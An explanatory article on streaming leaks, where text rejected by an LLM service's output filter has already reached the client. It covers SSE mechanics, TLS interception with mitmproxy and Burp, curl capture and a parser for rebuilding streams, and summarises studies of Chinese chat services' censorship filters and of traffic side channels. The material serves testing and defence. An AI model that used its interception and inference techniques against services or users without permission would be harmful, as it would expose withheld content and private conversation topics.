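# Streaming token leakage: filtered text that reaches the client in language model responses

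## How an answer is streamed and how filtered text can escape

Most language model services stream their answers, sending text to the user in pieces while the model is still generating it. Many also run an output filter, a check outside the model that decides whether generated text may go out to the user. If the filter rejects an answer after the first pieces have left the server, the client (the user's browser or app) already has text that the service meant to withhold. Text that escapes this way is called a streaming leak.

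Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five Chinese chat services in March 2025 for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They asked Qwen, Alibaba's service, who the leader of China is, and captured both the network traffic and the page in the browser. The server sent two full sentences naming Xi Jinping, but the page ended up with a content security warning in their place, so anyone who looked only at the page would have concluded that the filter had worked.

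### Why services send an answer in pieces

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a paper on privacy leaks in model output, gives the rule as

$$x_{i+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_i$ are the tokens so far, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. The service draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It must draw the first 299 tokens before it can draw token 300, so a filter cannot check the end of an answer in advance.

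Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model needs half a second to process the prompt and then generates 50 tokens per second. The first token is ready after 0.52 seconds, and a 600-token answer is complete after 12.5 seconds. Streaming lets the user start reading after about half a second, although the full answer still takes 12.5 seconds. Since few people read 50 tokens per second, the user hardly has to wait for more text after that.

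Streaming is usually an option that an application's developer switches on. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* explains that the company's API by default generates the whole output and then sends it in a single HTTP response. Developers may have to use streaming for very long answers. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* says that the client libraries for the Claude models require it when a request allows a very large output, because an ordinary HTTP request would time out.

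*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for a service whose filter judges only complete answers. The service can send text immediately and let harmful output reach the user before it is withdrawn, or it can hold everything until the filter has finished and lose the speed of streaming. OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate. The moderation scores that developers can request along with an answer arrive only once the full output is available, so an application that prints each piece on arrival gets them too late to block the text.

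### What travels over the connection

The usual format for streaming is server-sent events (SSE), a text format for sending a series of messages over one open HTTP response. Each message is an event. Here is a short invented response to a question about blue whales:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/event-stream

data: {"delta": "Blue", "finish_reason": null}

data: {"delta": " whales eat", "finish_reason": null}

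data: {"delta": " krill.", "finish_reason": null}

data: {"delta": "", "finish_reason": "stop"}

```

The first line gives the status code, and 200 means success. The second line is a header that sets the content type to `text/event-stream`, so the client reads what follows as a series of events. The blank line after it ends the headers.

From there on, the rules come from WHATWG's *Server-sent events*, part of the HTML standard that browser makers follow. A line beginning with `data:` carries an event's content, and a blank line ends the event and hands it to the application. If an event has several `data:` lines, the client joins them with line breaks. An `event:` line may give the event a type. A line that starts with a colon is a comment, which servers can send every 15 seconds or so to stop old proxies from closing a quiet connection. If the connection ends before an event's blank line,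 the browser discards the unfinished event and the page's code never receives it, but the bytes have still reached the user's machine.

SSE does not specify how to represent an answer. Each service defines the part in curly brackets, so the names in it vary. In the example, `delta` is the text that each event adds, and a client joins the deltas in order to rebuild the answer, "Blue whales eat krill." The `finish_reason` stays empty until the closing event. For the models it hosts, Microsoft then sets it to "stop" if the answer ended normally, "length" if it reached a size limit, or "content_filter" if a filter intervened. Anthropic calls this field `stop_reason` and sends it in the event before the one that closes the message.

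A delta need not line up with a word, or with a token. In the traffic that Ablove and colleagues captured, the chat service Kimi sent "The", " Op" and "ium" as three events, while Qwen packed " Wars were " into one. Clients have to join deltas exactly as they come, spaces included. (A filter that examined each of Kimi's deltas separately would never find the word "Opium".)

### Why the status code arrives before the verdict

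A web server normally marks a failed request with a status code, such as 400 for a bad request. A streaming server can't do this once it has started sending the answer. *RFC 9112*, the IETF standard for HTTP/1.1, puts the status code in the first line of a response, before the headers and content. The server therefore sends the code before the first delta, and HTTP offers no way to take it back. A server could hold the status line until the filter has passed the whole answer, but then it would not be streaming.

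The status code must also be 200, because WHATWG requires EventSource, the SSE reader built into browsers, to drop the connection if the response has any other status. The 200 at the top of a stream therefore means only that the stream opened. The output filter may still reject the answer several hundred tokens later.

Once a stream has begun, the server has to report any error inside it. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to filtering in the Gemini API, a request fails with an HTTP 400 error when a filter blocks the prompt or the answer, but if the client has asked for streaming, the error comes as an event. Errors unrelated to filtering are handled the same way. An overloaded Anthropic server would normally return status 529, but in a stream it sends an error event after the 200 status. Anthropic cautions developers that their usual error handling will not work for such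 cases.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* points out that an answer stopped by the company's streaming filter counts as a successful response with status 200, so a monitoring system that tracks only error rates will not register it.

### Which blocked answers can leak

Any of three mechanisms can leave a user without an answer, but only an output filter that acts late causes a streaming leak.

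When a service rejects a prompt, it does so before the model generates anything, so there is no answer text to leak. Microsoft and Anthropic return a 400 error when a prompt fails their checks. Ablove and colleagues saw Qwen do the same, while DeepSeek and Kimi opened a stream with status 200 and then sent an error event in place of the answer.

A model can also write a refusal itself, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. A refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" is then generated text like any other. Anthropic delivers it as an ordinary answer, while OpenAI has separate event types for refusals, including their deltas. Even if a model starts to comply and then refuses halfway through, everything it wrote stays in the final response, which is the answer as the service presents it after all filtering. A developer may well be unhappy with the first half of such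 an answer, but nobody tried to withhold it.

Rejection by an output filter is different because there is generated text to withhold. If the filter's verdict on a stretch of text comes before the service has sent anything, the user gets an error or a notice and nothing leaks. If part of the answer has already gone out, that part has leaked. Microsoft's *Content streaming* gives an example of a late verdict, from a mode that sends text before checking it. The request is for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". Words arrive one by one, each in its own event, followed by a closing event with the finish reason "content_filter" and a note that the text matches protected material. The flagged stretch runs from character 65 to 1,056. Microsoft applies these notes only to text it has already sent, so close to a thousand characters had reached the client before the stop.

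Filter interventions and model refusals are easy to confuse. Anthropic's interface gives the stop reason "refusal" when a filter intervenes, but not when Claude itself writes a refusal. Ablove and colleagues found that when DeepSeek rejected a prompt, its page showed no warning to distinguish this from a blocked answer or a refusal by the model. When Doubao, ByteDance's service, blocked an answer partway, the apology on the page looked like a normal reply. The researchers had to read the traffic itself to tell the cases apart, which takes an interception proxy or a similar tool.

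### Four texts that ought to agree

Once a filter has acted, up to four versions of an answer may be in existence, or at least in question.

The sent text is all the deltas the server put on the connection, joined in order. The displayed text is what the page or app shows after it processes the last event. The stored text is the copy the service keeps as conversation history and shows when the user reloads the page. The non-streamed text is what the service would have returned for the same generated tokens if the client had requested the whole answer in one piece.

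A streaming leak is the part of the sent text that a filter withheld from the final response. If the final response keeps only the beginning of the answer, the leak is whatever the client received after that. If the final response is empty or is an apology, the leak is all of the sent text.

Of the other three texts, the non-streamed one is the best stand-in for the final response, because the service assembles it after the verdict and sends nothing before then. The displayed text depends on the client's code, which may hide words that the client still has in memory. The stored text depends on when the service writes it. The phrase "for the same generated tokens" is needed because a model draws its tokens at random. Someone who resends the question with streaming turned off will probably get a different answer, and that difference is not evidence of a leak.

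The definition depends on the filter's verdict, not on whether the text is harmful. If a filter wrongly rejects a harmless recipe after half of it has been sent, that is a leak. A dangerous recipe that the filter wrongly passes is a filter error, not a leak. Microsoft lets a request complete unfiltered if its filtering system is down or too slow, and notes this in the response. This is a serious gap, but it isn't a leak either, because it affects streamed and non-streamed clients alike.

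Services differ in what they treat as the final response when a filter stops an answer. Microsoft normally returns no content when a non-streamed answer fails the filter, although in rare cases it returns part of a longer answer. A streaming client receives segments until the filter detects a problem. Compared with the empty non-streamed response, all of those segments count as leaked, including any that passed their own check. In Anthropic's example of a blocked answer, the response still contains the text that came before the stop. That text is part of the final response, so by the definition nothing has leaked between Anthropic and the developer.

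The developer can still create a leak between the application's server and the user's browser. Many applications run their own server, which receives the stream and passes it to the browser. If that server relays each delta immediately and then, on seeing the stop reason, tells the page to replace everything with an apology, the browser has already received the text that the application now withholds. Anyone looking for leaks therefore has to check each connection separately.

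### A ten-token answer blocked at token eight

Take an invented office assistant that can read internal documents. Its output filter rejects any answer containing three or more consecutive digits of a door or safe code. A visitor asks how to open the safe, and the model, left alone, would answer in ten tokens:

"The" · " office" · " safe" · " opens" · " with" · " 7" · "3" · "9" · "1" · "."

The service sends each token as soon as the model generates it and gives the filter a copy at the same time. The first seven tokens contain at most two digits, so the filter has no reason to reject them. The eighth completes "739". The filter rejects the answer, but the service has already sent the eighth token. The service stops the model and sends a closing event with the finish reason "content_filter", and the page replaces the text with a notice.

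| Party | What it holds at the end |
|---|---|
| Model server | Eight generated tokens; tokens nine and ten never came into being |
| Output filter | The same eight tokens and a verdict of "reject" |
| Client program | "The office safe opens with 739", then the closing event |
| User's screen | The notice, after a brief view of the eight tokens |
| Conversation history | The notice only |
| A client that made a non-streamed request | No text, with the finish reason "content_filter" |

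The sent text has eight tokens and the final response has none of them, so all eight have leaked. Only three of them contain part of the secret, but they reveal "739", which leaves the visitor ten codes to try.

The filter in this example is about as fast as a filter can be without holding text back. In practice, a filter takes time to reach a verdict, and the model keeps generating during that time. If the model generates $r$ tokens per second and the verdict arrives $d$ seconds after the offending token, the server sends roughly $r \times d$ more tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a delay of 0.02 seconds is enough to release the last digit. A delay of 0.4 seconds would release 20 tokens, twice the length of the whole answer.

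The conversation history row is the most likely to be wrong in practice. A service that saves tokens as they arrive would store all eight unless something deletes them afterwards. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a block, or clear the history, before they continue the conversation, because further requests will otherwise be refused too. An application that skips this step may also be keeping the partial answer.

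### The same leak without server-sent events

The eight tokens in the office example escaped because the service sent them before the filter had finished checking them. The same failure could happen over any connection that delivers text in parts, not only SSE.

WebSocket is the most common alternative. It keeps a two-way connection open between client and server, so the client can send several requests without reconnecting. OpenAI offers its API over WebSocket. The client sends an event to start a response, then receives events until the response completes or fails. xAI's *Advanced API Usage*, which documents the same option for the Grok models, states that event types and their order are identical to those of the ordinary stream. Switching to WebSocket therefore doesn't fix a filter that acts too late, because the deltas still arrive before the closing event. Plain chunked HTTP, in which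 the server sends the body as a series of blocks with no event format, has the same problem. It may be slightly worse for the developer, who has to invent a way to mark that a filter has cut the text short.

Some services use two connections at once. In the traffic that Ablove and colleagues recorded, Doubao sent its answers over SSE and sent the pop-up suggesting a change of subject over a separate WebSocket that stayed open for the whole session. The pop-up included an identifier for the conversation but not for the question, so the researchers had to work out which answer it referred to. A client would have to do the same before it could hide the answer, and because the two connections are independent, the warning may not arrive at the same time as the text.

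## Reading a stream in the browser, through a proxy and on the network

At the end of the office example, the user's screen showed a notice while the client program still held "The office safe opens with 739". To find that text, a tester has to record the stream, because the page no longer contains it. Browser developer tools can do this, and so can a command-line client or an interception proxy, a program between client and server that decrypts traffic once the client is configured to allow it. These tools are for services that the tester runs or has permission to test. Using at least two is best, because each leaves something out, and an event missing from the record looks like an event the server never sent.

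### Browser developer tools

Chrome's tools are the quickest to set up. Chrome records requests only while the tools are open, so the tester opens the Network panel before sending the prompt, then selects the request and opens its EventStream tab. According to *Network features reference*, the panel's manual by Basques and Emelianova, the tab covers events that a page receives through Fetch, EventSource or XHR, three interfaces that a page's code can use to make web requests. The tab therefore also works for a chat page that posts its prompt, which has to use Fetch or XHR because EventSource cannot send a POST request.

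Events appear in the tab while the stream is still running. Mozilla's *Bug 1236219*, a request for the same feature in Firefox, describes Chrome's tab as updating in real time. Ticking "Preserve log" beforehand keeps the record if the page reloads after a block.

Chrome shows WebSocket messages in a separate Messages tab, which lists only the last 100. If each message carries one token, the first 500 tokens of a 600-token answer will no longer be visible when the stream ends.

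Firefox lists events in the Response tab of its network panel, with columns for the data and the time by default. According to Mozilla's *Inspecting server-sent events*, the tester can add columns for the size, the event name and the event's identifier. The event name helps the tester tell text from pings. Firefox's list has failed in the past. In *Server sent events not displayed in the Network panel*, Honza reported a test page whose events showed up in Chrome's tools but not in Firefox's, so an empty list is worth checking with another tool.

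Both browsers list events, so the list may not include comment lines or an event cut off by a broken connection. The tester needs the raw bytes to see them.

### A command-line client

The command-line program curl prints a response body as the server sent it, including field names, comments and any unfinished event at the end. It normally collects its output and prints it in chunks, which may come later than the data did. The option described in curl's *--no-buffer* turns this off, so events appear as they arrive. A suitable command for an invented service is:

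```
curl --no-buffer --include \
     --trace-ascii trace.txt --trace-time \
     --header "Content-Type: application/json" \
     --data @request.json \
     https://chat.example/api/answer | tee stream.txt
```

The `--include` option adds the status line and headers to the output, and `tee` saves a copy while still showing it on the screen. The two trace options write a separate log with the time of each read from the network. An example in Everything curl shows these times to the microsecond. The log also contains the request, which may include an access key, so the tester should not share it.

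Because curl does not run the page's code, it cannot show what a user would have seen. It also sends a new request, which will probably get a different answer. To find the text behind a notice that has already appeared in a browser, the tester therefore needs a recording of the original request.

### An interception proxy

An interception proxy records the browser's own requests, so the tester can compare a stream with the page it produced. Two common ones are mitmproxy, which is free, and PortSwigger's Burp Suite.

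HTTPS should prevent anyone between client and server from reading the traffic. An ordinary proxy merely opens a pipe to the server and forwards encrypted data that it cannot decipher. mitmproxy's developers describe how their program gets around this:

1. The client asks the proxy for a connection to the server and begins to set up encryption.
2. The proxy pauses the client, makes its own encrypted connection to the real server and reads the names in the server's certificate.
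3. It generates a new certificate for the same names, signs it with its own certificate authority and presents it to the client.
4. The client accepts this certificate if the tester has installed the proxy's authority as a trusted one. Otherwise it drops the connection.

The proxy now has one encrypted connection to the client and another to the server, and it can read the plain text that passes between them. Some apps use certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates their developers chose in advance. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* warns that such an app will refuse the proxy's certificate unless the tester modifies the app. For one's own service, the easy solution is a test build without pinning.

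The proxy copies the bytes before they reach the browser, so hiding text in the page doesn't change the recording. When the page's script later replaces the answer with a notice, the recording still contains the answer.

Out of the box, mitmproxy reads a whole response before it forwards any of it, as mitmproxy's *Features* explains. The record is complete, but the user sees the answer all at once, and a client with a short timeout may give up. To keep the stream live, the tester has to turn on streaming with the option `stream_large_bodies`. By default mitmproxy then keeps no copy of the text it forwards. A second option, `store_streamed_bodies`, makes it keep one. Hils (2025), in *Mitmproxy 12*, announced this feature in April 2025, so older versions can either record a stream or pass it on live, but not both. The following command uses mitmdump, the version of the program without an interactive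 screen:

```
mitmdump --set stream_large_bodies=1 \
         --set store_streamed_bodies=true \
         --set flow_detail=4
```

It prints each response after it has ended. The last setting turns off truncation, which is easy to overlook. mitmproxy's *Options* gives a default display limit of 512 lines. An event in the simple format of the previous section takes two lines, so without that setting the display would stop after 256 events, less than half of a 600-token answer. The list of display formats has none for event streams, so the tester will read them as raw text.

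According to PortSwigger's *HTTP settings*, Burp Suite's Proxy tool passes streaming responses to the client in real time, and its Repeater tool, which resends single requests, updates its display as data arrives. Every other Burp tool closes the connection on a streaming response, so an automated run with one of them will not collect the answers. The tester needs to check two settings before a test. One makes Burp treat every response of type `text/event-stream` as a stream; for other formats, the tester adds the address by hand. The other, "Store streaming responses", must be on for the text to appear in the Proxy's history.

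A proxy next to the browser records only the last connection in the chain. If the application runs its own server and gets the answer from a model provider, the tester has to send that server's outgoing requests through a proxy as well.

### Reverse-proxy buffering

Many applications run behind a reverse proxy, a server that accepts requests on their behalf and passes the responses back. The reverse proxy nginx buffers responses by default, which can make a service look safer than it is. If an answer arrives in one piece, a tester may conclude that a filter checked it before release, when nginx had only collected the streamed events on the way.

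The gateway company API7 ran a test, described in its *Proxy Buffering*, in which a server sent three lines at two-second intervals. The client received all three together with nginx's default settings, but received each one as the server sent it when buffering was off.

The nginx documentation is less clear about how long nginx holds text. NGINX's guide to reverse proxies states that nginx sends nothing to the client until it has received the whole response. But the nginx developer Maxim Dounin, replying to a question from Jonathan M. (2011) in *Time To First Byte and proxy_buffering*, said that nginx can start sending before the response is complete, though it sends each buffer only once it is full. Under either account, if an answer is too short to fill a buffer, the client receives nothing until the response is complete.

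By Dounin's account, a long answer would arrive in bursts. NGINX's *Module ngx_http_proxy_module* gives the default buffer size as 4 or 8 kilobytes, depending on the platform. An event in the previous section's format takes about 50 bytes, so a 4-kilobyte buffer holds about 80 of them. At 50 tokens per second, with one token per event, the client would get a burst of text about every 1.6 seconds. Providers whose events are longer would send less text in each burst.

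Once the application has passed a forbidden sentence to nginx, nginx will deliver it, even if the filter rejects the sentence while it is still in nginx's buffer. An operator can turn buffering off with `proxy_buffering off`, and an application can turn it off for a single response by adding the header `X-Accel-Buffering: no`. By default, nginx strips that header before it replies, so its absence from a browser capture does not show whether the application sent it. A more reliable way to check for buffering is to connect to the application directly and compare the arrival times with those through nginx.

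### Rebuilding the answer from events

Once the tester has the raw bytes, the next job is to turn them back into text. Here is an invented stream in which the service returns two answers to one prompt:

```
: keep-alive

event: delta
data: {"answer": 0, "text": "The safe", "pad": "k3Vq"}

event: delta
data: {"answer": 1, "text": "I can't", "pad": "x"}

event: delta
data: {"answer": 0, "text": " is locked.", "pad": "Zp0aa1"}

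event: delta
data: {"answer": 1, "text": " say.", "pad": "9d"}

event: done
data: {"answer": 0, "text": "The safe is locked."}

event: done
data: {"answer": 1, "text": "I can't say."}

```

Someone who joined every `text` field in order would get "The safeI can't is locked. say.The safe is locked.I can't say." The service withheld none of this, but the result is three times as long as the first answer and looks as if something had gone wrong. A short Python function avoids the problem:

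```python
import json
from collections import defaultdict

def rebuild(raw):
    text = raw.decode("utf-8", errors="replace")
    text = text.replace("\r\n", "\n")
    *events, unfinished = text.split("\n\n")
    sent, closing = defaultdict(str), {}
    for block in events:
        kind, data = "message", []
        for line in block.split("\n"):
            if line.startswith("event:"):
                kind = line[6:].strip()
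            elif line.startswith("data:"):
                data.append(line[5:].removeprefix(" "))
        if not data:
            continue
        item = json.loads("\n".join(data))
        if kind == "delta":
            sent[item["answer"]] += item["text"]
        elif kind == "done":
            closing[item["answer"]] = item["text"]
    return sent, closing, unfinished
```

The function takes the response body, without the HTTP headers, and decodes all of it before splitting it at the blank lines. It skips comments, keeps the two answers separate, and adds only deltas to the sent text. It puts the closing events in a separate dictionary. It also returns any text after the last blank line, so the tester can read an unfinished event. To use the function with a real service, the tester would need to change the event types and field names.

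After rebuilding the text, the tester can compare `sent` with `closing`. They match in this stream. A sentence in `sent` that was missing from the closing event would have been good evidence of a streaming leak.

### Errors that look like leaks

Most false alarms come from skipping one of the steps in that function. The most common mistake is probably treating each chunk of network data as an event. In the mailing-list thread *Disabling proxy_buffering not working* (Zhang, 2019), a user had turned off nginx's buffering, but chunks still arrived merged. Dounin replied that HTTP lets any program along the route change chunk boundaries, and that nginx combines whatever chunks it has received by the time it sends. An event can therefore start in one chunk and end in the next. A program that parses chunk by chunk will drop or garble such events. It may also split a character such as "é", which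 takes up two bytes. Two captures of the same stream, one from each side of nginx, can then seem to contain different text.

A closing event can cause a more convincing false alarm. OpenAI's list of event types includes one for each text delta and another for when the text is done. If the closing event repeats the whole answer, a program that collects every text field will record the answer twice, and the extra copy will look like a large block of withheld text when compared with the final response. Some formats put the whole answer so far into every event. The tester should compare these events in order instead of joining them, because an event with less text than the one before it may mean that the service removed something.

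A program that ignores the field identifying parallel answers can mix their text together. If one answer complies with the prompt and another refuses, the mixed text looks like a single answer that a filter interrupted.

A keep-alive is a comment or ping event that contains no part of the answer. Padding is text of random length that a provider adds to each event to disguise its size. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft both send padding. In a capture, it appears as a field of meaningless characters, which a tester could mistake for an identifier or for encoded text that the service meant to hide.

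### What an outsider can infer without the keys

Padding protects against someone who cannot do any of the above, such as an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi network. Without the encryption keys an outsider cannot read a single event. TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, does however leave the size and timing of each message visible. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, give the relation as

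$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

where the plaintext is the message before encryption, the ciphertext is the message after it, and $C$ is a small constant.

If a service sends one token per event, the size of each message reveals the length of the token. For the eight tokens of the office answer, an outsider who subtracted the fixed part of each message would get 3, 7, 5, 6, 5, 2, 1 and 1. In 2024 Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky showed that such a sequence can be enough to guess at the answer, using a language model trained to write plausible sentences that fit the lengths. Their model might well have produced "The office safe opens with", but it could not have worked out the code, since all digits are equally long. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding a field of random length to each streamed token.

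McDonald and Bar Or tried to recognise the topic of a conversation, even when a service sends several tokens at a time. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each version to 28 models 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions using only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them. They held out 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

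Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% here. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the models and above 97% for 17. The paper's text gives 17 as the number above 98%, but its results table does not support this. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100.0%, while timing alone gave 64.3% at best.

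| Model and host | Tokens per event (estimate) | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.0 | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 1.0 | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 83.5% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 71.2% |

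Grouping tokens seems to help against attacks, but not consistently. Qwen2.5 Plus was among the easiest models to attack even though it sent more than four tokens at a time.

Real surveillance would be harder than the experiment, because very few conversations are about any given topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models they got 100% precision while catching a fifth of the target conversations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in a small test set. Their figures fit a set with about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. With a set of that size, one false alarm lowers the projected precision to 10.5% when the classifier catches half of the targets, and they report exactly 10.5% for four of the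 models. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, but they also expect a real attacker to do better with more training data or with several conversations from the same user.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while other providers declined to act or never replied. All of the measurements predate these fixes, except for a separate test of random padding. In that test, on GPT-4o mini hosted by Microsoft, padding lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, probably because it leaves the timing unchanged. McDonald and Bar Or still think padding is probably enough to remove the practical risk from current attacks.

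In simulations of two other defences on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, although it removed most of the risk for most other models. Mixing in fake messages lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3% but required two to three times as much traffic.

An outsider who uses this method can learn what a conversation is probably about from the size and timing of the service's messages, whether or not a filter acted on the answer. This could happen even if the filter worked perfectly. Padding does nothing against a streaming leak, because the client decrypts each event, ignores the padding and keeps the text.

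## What deployed services sent to the client when they blocked an answer

Ablove and colleagues recorded 6,000 test runs on five Chinese chat services and compared the decrypted streams with the text on the page. On all five, the client had received part or all of an answer by the time the output filter rejected it. One of the runs produced the Qwen answer about China's leader, which reached the browser even though the page ended up showing only a warning. Journalists and users have also watched answers appear and vanish on Microsoft and Google services, but their accounts mostly cover only what happened on the screen.

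### How the study worked

The services were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. The researchers worked with three experts on information controls in China to write 80 questions that seemed likely to trigger censorship. They prepared each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, making 240 queries. They sent each query to every service five times between 9 and 16 March 2025.

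A script operated the browser much as a person would. It opened a new chat, typed the query with short pauses between characters, waited for the response and saved the text on the page. It could not save text that had appeared and been removed before then, so the researchers also recorded the network traffic.

The researchers learned what a block looks like at each service by comparing the traffic with the saved page. Qwen sends an error with the field `stage:output`, DeepSeek ends the stream with the finish reason `content_filter`, and Kimi sends its own error code. Doubao and Baidu-Chat send no explicit error. The researchers identified blocks at Doubao by a fixed apology in the text together with a pop-up suggesting a change of subject. For Baidu-Chat, they inferred a block when the page showed much less than the traffic contained.

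Baidu-Chat and Qwen sometimes displayed a warning but left the complete answer on the page.

### Where each service blocked

A service can block a query when it arrives, around the time of any web search, or while sending the answer. Part of the answer can leak only in the last case.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once (of 240) | Blocks before any answer text | Blocks during output |
|---|---|---|---|
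| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 108 | 396 |
| Kimi | 117 | 181 | 203 |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 87 | 143 |
| Qwen | 62 | 165 | about 58 |
| Doubao | 14 | 89% of its blocks | 11% of its blocks |

The last two columns count runs, and some of their figures are differences between published numbers. The DeepSeek row assigns 143 blocks to the output filter, whereas the paper assigns them to the input filter. The paper's version must be a slip, because it also gives output blocks as 62.2% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, which is 143. DeepSeek's input filter also blocked the same queries in all five runs, so the 143 blocks, which the paper spreads over 70 queries, could not be input blocks.

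Excluding Doubao, the services blocked about 800 runs during output, or 13% of all runs in the study. Qwen and Doubao blocked mostly at input. Qwen, Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi all rejected "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at input in both Chinese scripts. Baidu-Chat blocked only one run at input and usually let the model answer, so it had far more answers to withdraw.

### How much of a blocked answer reached the client

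In a talk about the study, Ablove and colleagues went through Qwen's streamed response to the query "Tell me about mass surveillance in China." Qwen first sent search results, including pages from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch. It then sent about 120 words of the answer, a few words per event, covering the monitoring of daily life and a mobile app the authorities used in Xinjiang. The text stopped in the middle of a sentence about CCTV cameras, and the next event was the error. On the page, a content security warning replaced the answer.

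To find out how typical this was, the researchers counted the tokens in blocked and successful answers. For DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked and successful answers had fairly similar average lengths, and the researchers concluded that the client gets almost the whole answer even when the filter rejects it. DeepSeek's blocked answers varied much more in length than its successful ones, so some must have stopped early. Kimi's blocked answers were clearly shorter than its complete ones.

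This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows how long a blocked answer would have been without the block. If sensitive questions tend to get longer answers, a blocked answer could match the average length of a successful one and still be missing its second half. The conclusion is strongest for cases like the question about China's leader, where the text in the traffic reads as finished.

The comparison leaves out Doubao because Doubao blocked so few answers during output. When it did block one, it sent most of the answer as normal, then stopped and sent its apology.

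Baidu-Chat sent complete answers, but its page displayed only part of them, sometimes only a word or two. In one example from the talk, an answer about Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, the page showed one 28-word sentence, while the traffic contained about 250 words, including a passage on how Mao used the movement to consolidate power.

The Baidu-Chat figures are less certain than the others because a fault in the page can also cut text short. Ablove and colleagues rule out browser lag because particular queries produced the same result in repeated runs. But only 13 of Baidu-Chat's queries were cut short in all five runs, while at least 147 were cut short in one or more, since other kinds of block account for at most 39 of the 186 queries in the table. (The paper gives 82 instead of 147, which is too low to fit its own totals.) Some of the 396 cases may therefore be display faults. Kimi,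 DeepSeek and Qwen sent explicit filter errors, and their output blocks alone total about 400.

### Search results that arrived before the block

The researchers ran every service with web search on. On average, Kimi returned 27 links per query, Baidu-Chat 23.6, DeepSeek 18, Doubao 6 and Qwen 5.2. If a service blocks after the search, the client already has these links, even if it receives none of the answer.

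Kimi did this in 121 runs and Baidu-Chat in 69. Kimi sent the search results first, then an event instructing the page to remove them, and then the filter error. The removal event is a retraction, and it cannot take back results the client has already received.

Seven of the 33 websites that appeared most often in the search results, including Wikipedia and The New York Times, are inaccessible from mainland China. The results included a Wikipedia link in 33 of DeepSeek's runs. DeepSeek blocked 27 of those runs during output and one more after the search. For a user in a country that blocks Wikipedia, the list of sources may be as useful as the answer.

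### Why a query leaked in one run and not in the next

The researchers found 349 combinations of a service and a query in which the service blocked the answer during output at least once. In only 29 of them did this happen in all five runs. (Their counts for the individual services add up to 32, which hardly changes the picture.)

Input filters were far more consistent than output filters because an input filter checks the same question every time, while an output filter checks an answer that can vary between runs. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in each language, because the question is hard to answer without naming Xi Jinping. With a broader question, the model may mention the forbidden subject in one run and leave it out in the next.

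The 349 combinations produced about 800 blocks, an average of 2.3 in five runs. A tester who had sent each query once would therefore have missed more than half of the combinations that leaked at some point, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that a query won't leak.

### What the March 2025 figures leave open

The researchers picked queries to provoke a block, so the percentages don't measure how often the services block ordinary queries. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the test queries at least once, but it would presumably block far fewer questions about recipes or spreadsheets. The study is better evidence of what happens once a filter acts than of how often it acts.

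The researchers tested only the first question in a new chat. In a long conversation, a filter might also react to earlier turns. They worked from the United States, then checked the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found no differences in how the blocking worked. They did not test from mainland China, where a company could run a different version.

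The services changed during the project. Alibaba opened Qwen to the public, having previously offered it only through its business console, and Baidu-Chat began to host DeepSeek's models. The researchers say in their talk that the leaks may not last. The measurements cover five services in one week, and a new test would be needed to show whether any of them leaks today. Ablove and colleagues have published the raw streams and the text from the pages, so others can check the old results and repeat the comparison.

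### What later studies of the filters measured

Later work on these companies' filters mostly covers their APIs and rejected prompts. It helps show how often the filters act, but not what a chat page's traffic contains after a block.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how rarely filters interfere with everyday material. Eight models from Chinese providers made 23,736 attempts at questions about company reports, and filters blocked 18 of them, or 0.08%. Mentions of Chinese political leaders in the reports caused most of these refusals. A Ralph Lauren filing set off two filters because it mentioned disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Whether a filter acted also depended on the request's route to the model, so a result for one route may not hold for another.

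The blocking rate can be far higher for more sensitive material. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how well models gather information, Alibaba Cloud's filter blocked every step of the tasks about the Chinese politicians Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng.

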